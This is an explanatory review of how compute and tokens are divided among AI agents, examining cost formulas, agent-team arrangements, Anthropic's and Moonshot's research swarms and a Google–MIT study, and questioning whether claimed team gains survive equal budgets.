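# Scaling laws for agent systems: how compute and tokens are divided among AI agents, and what the division buys

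## Agents, tokens and what counts as an equal budget

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a task, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Agents now write software, search the web and work through company accounts, alone or in teams. Every agent costs money to run, so anyone building a team has to decide how many agents to use, how to connect them and how much text each may read and write. Researchers who study scaling laws for agent systems measure how those choices affect cost and performance, and try to express the relationship as a formula where they can.

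Much of the debate in the field is about whether teams of agents beat single agents. It is hard to follow without tracking resources such as tokens and compute, because a team nearly always uses more of at least one of them than a single agent does, and researchers differ on which to hold equal.

### The loop and its bill

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In each session, the user makes requests in a running conversation, and the agent works through each request in steps. A step is one model call plus any tool calls it produces. The average request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

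The model retains no information between calls, so the harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory, resends the entire history at every step (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*). That history includes the instructions, the earlier messages and the contents of every file the agent has opened. The context window is the most text a model can take in at one call. It is measured in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the largest windows now hold around a million tokens. When a session nears the limit, the harness can summarize the history and continue from the summary. Zhu and colleagues saw this in 9.7% of sessions.

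Providers bill by the token, at several rates. Input tokens are the ones the model reads. Completion tokens are the ones it writes, including hidden reasoning that the user never sees, and they cost the most. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and can reuse cheaply, provided nothing earlier in the prompt has changed. Park and colleagues write the cost of one call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

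where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the uncached input, O the output, and each p the matching price. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page the prices are $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

Take an invented coding job at those prices. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 1,800, so the history grows by 2,000. Here is the bill if the job takes 50 steps, and if it takes 200:

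| | Tokens, 50 steps | Cost | Tokens, 200 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $0.94 | 418,000 | $3.34 |
| History reread from the cache | 3,332,000 | $0.67 | 43,382,000 | $8.68 |
| Completion tokens | 10,000 | $0.40 | 40,000 | $1.60 |
| Total | 3,460,000 | $2.01 | 43,840,000 | $13.62 |

The calculation leaves out the surcharge for writing to the cache, which is a quarter of the input price in the price list Park and colleagues use. Input makes up 80% of the cost of the shorter job and 88% of the cost of the longer one. The longer job has four times as many steps but costs nearly seven times as much, because each step's input includes everything before it. Without a cache discount, the 50-step job would cost $28.

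Real bills are similar. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, rereading history accounted for 59.5% of the cost, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. The median step read about 119,000 cached tokens and wrote 214. A cached token was priced at a tenth of a new one. At Fable's ratio of one fortieth, rereading would make up a smaller share of the cost. At the company behind *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of the tokens sent to Claude came from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%.

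Using more tokens on a problem does not reliably solve it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 real software bugs four times, and ranked the four attempts by cost. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Token use on the same task could also vary by a factor of up to thirty between runs, so comparing two systems on a handful of runs is very unreliable.

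### Five ways to arrange agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent systems into five arrangements, and most later literature fits this scheme.

A single agent keeps the whole task in one loop and one history. It still counts as single if it checks its own work. Independent agents each attempt the task without seeing one another's work, and a last step merges their outputs. Kim and colleagues join the outputs, while other designs take a vote. An orchestrator divides the task among workers, reads their reports and may send them out for another round. Debating peers have no leader, and each reads what the others wrote and responds, for a fixed number of rounds. A hybrid has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between workers.

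The table gives the number of model calls for n agents that take up to k steps each, over r rounds, with p extra rounds of messages between peers in the hybrid. The last column shows the counts for three agents, ten steps, two rounds and one peer round.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | no one | k | 10 |
| Independent agents | each agent with the merging step | nk + 1 | 31 |
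| Orchestrator with workers | orchestrator with each worker | rnk + r | 62 |
| Debating peers | every agent with every other | rnk + 1 | 61 |
| Hybrid | as with an orchestrator, plus some workers with each other | rnk + r + p | 63 |

These are orders of growth, not exact counts. An orchestrator may well need one call to divide the job and another to merge the results. Kim and colleagues also give a larger figure for the hybrid, (r + p)nk, in which each peer round counts as a full round of work by every agent. This would bring the example to 90 calls. Some systems choose which agents to run for each task, which is called selective activation.

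Counting calls also ignores their length. A single agent's calls get longer as its history grows, while a worker starts with a short history. But splitting work among agents adds messages, which also use tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as roughly 2m, since one agent writes it and another reads it. An orchestrator with a window of W tokens can read at most W/m such messages at once. With a million-token window and 5,000-token reports, that is 200 workers. The orchestrator also misses any details that workers leave out of their reports, whereas a single agent has all the details in its context but uses tokens rereading them.

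### Scaling laws, and the claim that more agents always help

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from the resources used. The best-known ones concern model training. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the compute used to train it.

Agent systems need more variables than that. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a production function from economics, Y = A · f(K, L, M) · e^ε, where Y is the quality of an answer, A is the model's built-in ability, K is computing capital, L is human labor, M is the tokens consumed along the way, and ε is chance. Some of these inputs can replace one another. A small model that reasons at length may reach the same answer as a large one that replies at once, so a token count alone predicts little. A team's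 results also depend on the number of agents, how they are arranged, the volume of messages and the task. The formula that Kim and colleagues fit has 20 parameters, which cover the model's capability, the number of agents, the number of tools, how well a single agent already does, and several measures of coordination.

The first studies used simpler methods and reported more hopeful results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, asked a model the same question up to 40 times and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with one try. The method also improved results across several models and subjects.

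That is a real result about voting, but it is much narrower than the title suggests. In the basic method, each "agent" is one call to a model, with no tools and no loop. The budgets are also unequal. Computation per token grows roughly with a model's size, so if the answers are of similar length, forty from the small model take about seven times the computation of one from the large model. The small model matched the large one with about 15 answers, which still take nearly three times the computation.

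Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, went further and proposed a "collaborative scaling law." They arranged agents in networks where each node refines a piece of work and a critic on each link between nodes suggests improvements. Since the critics count as agents, a fully connected network of 64 nodes contains well over a thousand. Quality followed an S-shaped curve:

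f(N) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log N − α))) + δ

Here N is the number of nodes, δ the floor, γ the height of the rise, α the point on the logarithmic scale where the rise is steepest, and β how steep it is. Most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents.

Qian and colleagues compared their networks with majority voting using the same number of model calls, and voting gained only 0.9%. But the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. Going from one node to sixteen made the finished work 7.5 times longer, and they acknowledge that length helps on some of their measures. The curve's four constants also have to be fitted separately for each network shape, over sizes from 1 to 64, so the curve describes those experiments decently but is a weak basis for predicting others.

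Later work has mostly found limits. In *EMS* (2026), a study of voting on graduate-level science questions, going from 9 to 13 available voters raised token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 1.52%. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, passed work down a line of identical agents and found diminishing returns, and performance did not rise steadily as the line grew. Voting can also hurt performance when actions build on one another. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports an experiment on live websites in which an agent generated several candidate actions at each step and took the most common one. Success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

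### What to hold equal

A fair comparison gives the team and the single agent the same budget. That budget can be measured in completion tokens, total tokens, turns, dollars or seconds, and two systems that match on one measure can differ on the others.

The invented coding job from earlier can be used to compare a single agent that finishes in 50 steps with an orchestrator and four workers. Each worker starts from the same 20,000 tokens, takes 15 steps of the same size as before and adds a 1,000-token report. The orchestrator makes one call to divide the job and another to merge the reports, writing 1,000 tokens each time. Every call takes ten seconds, including tool use. The workers run in parallel, and no agent can use another's cache. In this example, the two systems do the job equally well.

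| Quantity | Single agent | Team | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tokens | 10,000 | 18,000 | single agent |
| Total tokens | 3.46 million | 2.10 million | team |
| Turns (model calls) | 50 | 62 | single agent |
| Dollars, with cache discount | $2.01 | $2.83 | single agent |
| Dollars, without discount | $28.00 | $17.40 | team |
| Elapsed time | 500 seconds | 170 seconds | team |

Which system finishes depends on which of these quantities is capped, so an experimenter could honestly publish a result favoring either one. If each gets 12,000 completion tokens, the single agent finishes and the team does not. If each gets 2.5 million total tokens, the team finishes and the single agent stops after its 41st step.

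Completion tokens are a fair measure of how much agents reason and write, but they leave out reading. A budget set in completion tokens therefore favors the system that reads more, which on a long job is often the single agent. A cap on total tokens gives reading too much weight, because it counts a cached token the same as a generated one, although the generated one costs 200 times as much at Fable's prices. Turns are easy to count, but a turn may be a one-line command or twenty pages of reasoning.

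Cost in dollars is the closest measure to what a buyer cares about, but it changes whenever providers change their prices. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, tested a common way of saving tokens, in which the harness blanks out all but the latest ten tool results. Compared with leaving the history alone, this cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached tokens had no discount, but raised them by 87% and 116% when cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the full price. Costs rose because blanking an old result changes the prompt at that point, so the provider has to process everything after it again. The price lists cited in the paper put cached tokens at between a fortieth and a tenth of the input price, so a method that saves raw tokens may well cost more money.

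Teams should finish sooner than single agents because their workers can run in parallel, but whether they do depends on the job. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team of small models answered in 7.9 seconds, while a single agent on the same model took 21.8, even though the team made more calls. The team's shorter prompts accounted for much of the difference. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition on managing industrial equipment, in which the multi-agent runs used about half as many tokens on average as the single-agent runs but took the longest. The two groups had different tasks, so those figures cannot settle which design is better, but they show that tokens and time can rank the same runs differently.

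The size of the budget matters as well as its unit. *PACE* (2026), which pools earlier comparisons at matched thinking tokens, finds teams ahead on average at the smallest budget and behind at the larger ones. It also matters whether the limit applies to every run or only to the average. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) caps each system's completion tokens in every episode, including those in messages between agents. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial. Whichever they matched, their single agents averaged 7.2 turns and their hybrid teams 44.3.

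## Parallel web research by teams of agents

AI companies have reported some of their largest gains from agent teams on web research. Two systems have enough public detail to examine closely. Anthropic released its Research feature in 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an "agent swarm" with its Kimi K2.5 model in early 2026. In both, an orchestrator sends out workers that search in parallel. Neither company held total compute equal when it compared its team with a single agent.

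### One query through Anthropic's system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses the example of a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator first plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory, because the harness truncates any history longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates workers, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. For this request, each worker might take a group of companies.

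Each worker searches in its own context window, often making three or more tool calls at once. After each batch of results, it assesses their quality, identifies what is missing and chooses its next query. It sends the orchestrator its findings but not its search history. The orchestrator waits for all the workers to finish, combines their findings and decides whether to send out more. Once the orchestrator has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources, and the user receives the finished report. The single agent that Anthropic tried on this query searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

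Anthropic improved the system mainly by rewriting its prompts. Early orchestrators sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. They also gave vague instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one worker to investigate the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers responded with explicit rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten workers.

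### The 90.2% gain

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is relative, so it could be a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 40 to 76. Anthropic does not report the scores or how many tokens each system used.

Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. If the test runs were typical, the 90.2% gain comes from comparing a team with a single agent that used about a quarter as many tokens. The two also differed in the number of context windows and the model doing the searching. To isolate the effect of teamwork, Anthropic would have to give a single agent as many tokens as the whole team. A set of independent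 agents would be a second useful control.

Anthropic says teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." That was a decent argument for teams in 2025, when a single agent with a 200,000-token window could not easily use four times the tokens, and each extra worker added another window. The argument is weaker now because harnesses let a single agent continue for millions of tokens by summarizing its history.

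### What it means to explain 80% of the variance

Anthropic also analyzed results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

Explained variance measures how closely results follow a predictor:

R² = 1 − (squared error left after using the predictor) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

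Explaining 80% of the variance means that knowing how many tokens a run used removes four-fifths of the squared error in predicting its performance. It doesn't mean that tokens cause 80% of success, and it doesn't show how much another million tokens would help.

The 80% figure also depends on how widely the budgets vary. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 10 points of accuracy, and other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the budgets have a standard deviation of two doublings, tokens explain 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%, of the variance. If they have a standard deviation of half a doubling, tokens explain only 25 / (25 + 100), or 20%, even though each doubling still adds 10 points. Anthropic does not report the range of budgets in its analysis, or whether each data point is a question or a whole configuration, so Anthropic's 80% may not apply to other systems.

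Token use also may not be what causes the gains. Tool results count toward token use, so the total partly reflects the number of searches. And a relation across many runs can disappear within a single task, as it nearly did when Bai and colleagues compared cheap and expensive attempts at the same software bug. Even if tokens do cause the gains, the finding doesn't favor teams, because it concerns total token use, not the number of agents. If anything, it makes it more likely that much of the 90.2% came from using more tokens.

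According to the same post, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. A team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so this doesn't show that the upgrade would beat a team. But it suggests that a team built to make up for a weak model may lose its advantage when the next model is released.

### Moonshot's trained orchestrator

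Anthropic's engineers wrote their orchestrator's rules by hand. Moonshot instead trained its orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such training, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial case it reviewed in which the company disclosed training the orchestrator this way.

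The *Kimi K2.5* technical report (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator with two extra tools. One creates a worker with a name and a set of instructions, and the other assigns it a task. Only the orchestrator is trained. The workers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool result. The team froze the workers because the final answer is a poor guide to how well each of them did. It can be correct even if one worker did badly, or wrong even if most did well.

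The reward for a completed task has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. Without it, training can end in what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether delegation would help. Since r_parallel could also lead the orchestrator to create workers needlessly, r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward is r_perf alone.

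The training tasks, such as broad searches and the analysis of long documents, are difficult to finish one step at a time within the limits. The orchestrator's prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. But the report does not compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same tools, so it is unclear how much the training itself contributed.

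Moonshot limits the length of a run in critical steps, a count of the longest chain of steps that have to happen in sequence. A run consists of stages. In each stage t the orchestrator takes some steps, usually one, and may start a group of workers:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest worker in stage t)

A hypothetical job needs 100 steps of searching. If a team does it, the orchestrator uses one step to create the workers and another to merge their results.

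| Division of the work | Steps per worker | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | none | 100 | 100 |
| Three workers, uneven | 20, 30, 50 | 52 | 102 |
| Three workers, even | 33, 33, 34 | 36 | 102 |
| Even, plus two redundant workers | 33, 33, 34, 34, 34 | 36 | 170 |

The measure rewards an even split, which is sensible if the aim is to finish quickly. In the last row, the redundant workers add two-thirds to the total work but don't change the number of critical steps, so the measure neither rewards nor penalizes the orchestrator for adding them. The survey therefore overstates the measure's benefits when it says that it penalizes false parallelism.

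### Results with and without the swarm

The swarm beat a single Kimi K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks in the report. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, where agents collect large sets of facts and are scored on both completeness and accuracy, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. The largest relative gain, from 41.6% to 58.3%, was on a benchmark that Moonshot built from tasks that suit a swarm, such as reading more than 100 documents.

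Most of the BrowseComp gain disappears against a better single agent. The single agent that scored 60.6% failed a question if its history exceeded its context window of 256,000 tokens. The Kimi Team also ran a single agent with a harness that discards the history at a set length and lets the agent continue, which scored 74.9%. This simple fix recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The single agent on WideSearch ran without it, so the gain there might shrink as well.

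The remaining 3.5 points still do not come from a comparison at equal budgets. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator can take up to 15 steps and each worker up to 100, so each added worker raises the total limit by 100 steps. The report does not give the number of tokens either system used.

Anthropic's more recent models show a similar gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.73% for its best single-agent setup and 86.57% for a team, after correcting for answers that the agents reached by unintended routes. In July 2026, Anthropic tested teams of up to ten Claude Opus 5 agents that exchange messages. The ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent.

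| Model | Best single agent | Team | Gain in points | Share of single agent's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 33% |

The gain of about three points in each case is much smaller than 90.2%, although that figure came from a different test and an older model. Kim and colleagues, who tried to match budgets on web browsing, also found much smaller gains. Three points matter more as scores approach 100%, and removing a third of the remaining errors would matter a lot to some users. But the Opus 5 teams cost more as agents were added, so these results also can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of spending.

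### Time saved and tokens spent

Running ten searches at once can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of searches or the tokens they use. Anthropic reported in a 2025 post that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its own early agents, which searched one at a time. The figure therefore mostly measures the effect of doing the same kind of work in parallel.

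A team of agents usually does more total work than a single agent. According to Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. Anthropic adds that teams often take longer overall because of the extra computation, and that the main benefit of parallel agents is "thoroughness, not speed."

Moonshot, by contrast, reports that a swarm of agents saves time. On WideSearch, the single agent took 3 times as long as the swarm to reach a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. The single agent's time roughly quadrupled between those two targets, and the swarm's time also rose. Moonshot AI's launch post for *Kimi K2.5* gives the same range, 3 to 4.5 times, as a reduction in critical steps, so the times may really be step counts. The two are equivalent only if steps take about equally long. The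 post also reports an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests, but none of these figures measures token use.

Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 workers, three times as many as K2.5, but Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still reports that wide searches take 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps. Either the extra workers don't shorten the longest chain of steps any further, or Moonshot has reused the old figure.

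The Opus 5 tests suggest that the returns to adding workers diminish quickly. Compared with a single agent that had a budget of 10 million tokens, a team of five was 5.6 times as fast and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. The team of ten therefore took only about 5% less time than the team of five. Anthropic calculated these times by converting each agent's tokens into seconds at fixed speeds, adding the time its tools took, and using the slowest agent's total. This method removes the effect of busy servers, but it makes teams look faster than they are if waiting for a teammate's message doesn't count as tool time.

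These speedups are compatible with the January warning. A team can easily finish before a single agent that works through millions of tokens in sequence, but it may well finish after one that solves the task with a tenth of the team's tokens.

### Which tasks split well

Search suits parallel work because its parts are often independent. An agent can look up one company's board without knowing another's. In a demonstration covered in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* (2026), an orchestrator asked to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches created 100 workers to research them. A worker can also read dozens of pages and return only a short list, so the orchestrator's context window fills slowly. Because the workers mostly read, they rarely interfere with one another. If two of them run the same search, they waste tokens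 but don't risk breaking a file, as they would if both were editing it.

In some research questions, each clue depends on the one before, so extra workers can only try different guesses about the next step.

Anthropic's 2025 post advised against teams for work where all agents need the same context or where the parts depend heavily on one another. It put most coding in this group, although a large team of agents later formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The January 2026 post advises against splitting up the planning, writing and testing of one feature, because each handoff loses the reasons behind earlier decisions. In one experiment, agents assigned to plan, implement, test and review used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic has also seen companies spend months building teams of agents, then find that better instructions for a single agent worked just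 as well.

The speedup from using more agents depends on the kind of work. In one coding task from the Opus 5 tests, agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Five agents reached a score of 60% on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as one agent did, less than half the speedup that five agents achieved on web search.

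## The Google and MIT study of 260 agent configurations

Anthropic and Moonshot tested their teams mainly on web research, which suits teams. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared teams with single agents on a much wider range of work. Their study is best known for claiming that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, and that a formula can pick the best arrangement of agents 87% of the time. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. A 2026 revision added 80 configurations and two benchmarks, and several of the original results became weaker.

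### Nine models on six benchmarks

A configuration is one model in one of the five arrangements on one benchmark. The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. A standard team had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement included one. All arrangements used the same prompts and tools.

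Finance Agent has 50 questions for an entry-level financial analyst. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 web research tasks, WorkBench has 100 office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and PlanCraft has 100 tasks in which the agent crafts items in the game Minecraft. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs, and in Terminal-Bench they do tasks on a command line. The last two are expensive to run, so Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

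The table shows success rates averaged across models. The last two columns compare the best team with the single agent.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Weakest team | Best team | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 5 | 34.9% | about 55% (independent) | 63.1% (orchestrator) | +28.2 | +80.8% |
| WorkBench | 16 | 62.9% | about 56% (independent) | 66.4% (peers) | +3.5 | +5.6% |
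| BrowseComp-Plus | 3 | 31.8% | about 21% (independent) | 34.7% (peers) | +2.9 | +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% (orchestrator) | 35.0% (independent) | +0.6 | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 52.2% | 44.4% (independent) | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | 4 | 56.8% | 17.0% (independent) | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 | −39.1% |

The study's headline results range from a relative gain of 80.8% (28.2 points) for orchestrator teams in finance to a relative loss of 70.0% (39.8 points) for independent agents in PlanCraft. Gains and losses roughly canceled out, with an average relative change of −0.3% across all benchmarks and all four kinds of team.

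Independent agents were the weakest team on five of the six benchmarks. The study joined their outputs instead of taking a vote, so these results provide little evidence about how well voting works.

The averages for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench include a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose configurations are not counted in the 260. Without it, the single-agent average on SWE-bench Verified drops to 48.8%.

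### Why finance gained and Minecraft lost

One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent does it in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrator splits the same job among three workers, one to look up the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third worker does anything useful, and the other two just add messages.

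The finance questions, by contrast, can be split into parts that workers can start without each other's results. A single agent searches for merger news, then company filings, then whatever those searches left open, and covers none of them in depth. An orchestrator can give news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combine their findings.

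The results fit this explanation better than one based on single-agent performance. Single agents scored between 32% and 35% on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, but the best teams improved on those scores by 28.2, 2.9 and 0.6 points, respectively. If room for improvement mattered most, the gains should have been similar.

The study has no independent measure of how well a task splits. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. But the score barely separates Finance Agent (0.407), where teams gained the most, from PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost the most. SWE-bench Verified scores 0.255, well below the threshold, yet teams did slightly worse than single agents there. The score also depends partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so using it to predict team performance is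 circular.

### The budgets were not equal

The settings Kim and colleagues list are inconsistent with their statement that they matched total iterations. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations. Three debating peers each had three rounds of three iterations, or 27 in total. Three workers under an orchestrator each had up to five rounds of three, or 45 in total, not counting the orchestrator's own turns. *PACE* classifies the budgets as only approximately matched, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* notes that the study describes no token limit enforced during a run.

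The study's measure of coordination overhead compares turns:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

For hybrid teams this is (44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 515%. The paper also presents these percentages as token budgets of 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's, but they are calculated from turns, not tokens.

Its token figures have a different problem. It reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents. With a success rate of 46.6% and the stated mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, the figure should be about 0.1. The unit is probably wrong, since 67.7 successes per million tokens would mean a plausible 6,900 tokens per trial. Whatever the unit, dividing each success rate by the matching figure shows how many tokens the arrangements used relative to one another:

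| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Reported successes per 1,000 tokens | Implied tokens (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Debating peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 13.6 | 4.8 |

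Single agents and hybrids have almost the same success rate but very different successes per token, so the hybrids appear to have used nearly five times as many tokens. Total tokens clearly did not match across arrangements, though reasoning tokens may have, with messages and rereading making up the difference.

*PACE* proposes a sensible rule for comparisons with unequal budgets. A team's gain counts as evidence for teamwork only if the single agent had at least as many resources, and a team's loss counts against it if the single agent had no more. By that rule, the PlanCraft result is strong evidence against those teams, since they lost heavily despite having more turns. The finance result is weaker evidence for teams, because a single agent with 45 iterations instead of 10 might have closed much of the 28-point gap. The extra iterations could easily have closed the 2.9-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus.

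### Larger teams and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues fit a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is well above 1, doubling a team's size roughly triples its turns. The last column of the table shows how many tokens each turn could use if the whole team had to share 4,800.

| Agents | Turns | Turns per agent | Tokens per turn |
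|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 880 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 204 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 9.1 | 132 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 11.4 | 70 |
| 10 | 156.7 | 15.7 | 31 |

An agent can't do much reasoning in 31 tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, but the ceiling depends on the token budget. Ten agents sharing a million tokens would have about 6,400 per turn.

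The formula is only a rough guide, even for small teams. It predicts 5.5 turns for a single agent, which actually took 7.2. For three agents it predicts 23.6, but three independent agents took 11.4 and three debating peers took 26.1. Its R² of 0.974 comes from a fit to the averages for each arrangement, which hide most of the variation. The main experiments had no standard team larger than four, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations.

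A separate experiment tested teams of three, five, seven and nine agents, using two of Google's models. With the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of debating peers peaked with fewer agents, and orchestrator teams gained little beyond five. These results support diminishing returns, but the peak at seven is difficult to reconcile with a hard ceiling of three or four agents.

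The study also tested 13 teams that mixed models on BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed groups of debating peers scored 2.0 points higher.

Orchestrator teams seemed to do better when the workers had the stronger model. GPT-5 workers under a GPT-5 nano orchestrator scored 21%, against 19% with the two models swapped. Claude teams scored 42% with stronger workers and 37% with a stronger orchestrator, and Gemini teams scored 23% and 18%. Anthropic's Research system gives the stronger model to the orchestrator instead. Three results in the same direction are suggestive, but gaps of two to five points on 100 tasks could easily be chance.

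The study's results conflict on whether a Claude team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers outperforms an all-strong team. Kim and colleagues report that the mixed team did 31% better, scoring 42% against 32%. But their detailed results put the mixed team one point behind, which means the all-strong team scored 43%. The mixed team therefore has an advantage only if the 32% figure is correct.

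### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. In their January 2026 summary, they describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries into the final result.

The ratio of failure rates is much lower, at 1.18. In the table of success rates above, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents failed 53.4%. The ratio could not be 17, because 17 times 53.4% is far more than 100%. The revised paper also reports this simpler ratio, as about 1.1 to 1.3.

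The larger numbers come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' execution records. The paper describes them as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. But independent agents don't coordinate, and the paper's count of error types gives them a coordination failure rate of 0%, so it is unclear what the 17.2 measures. It shouldn't be read as a number of mistakes.

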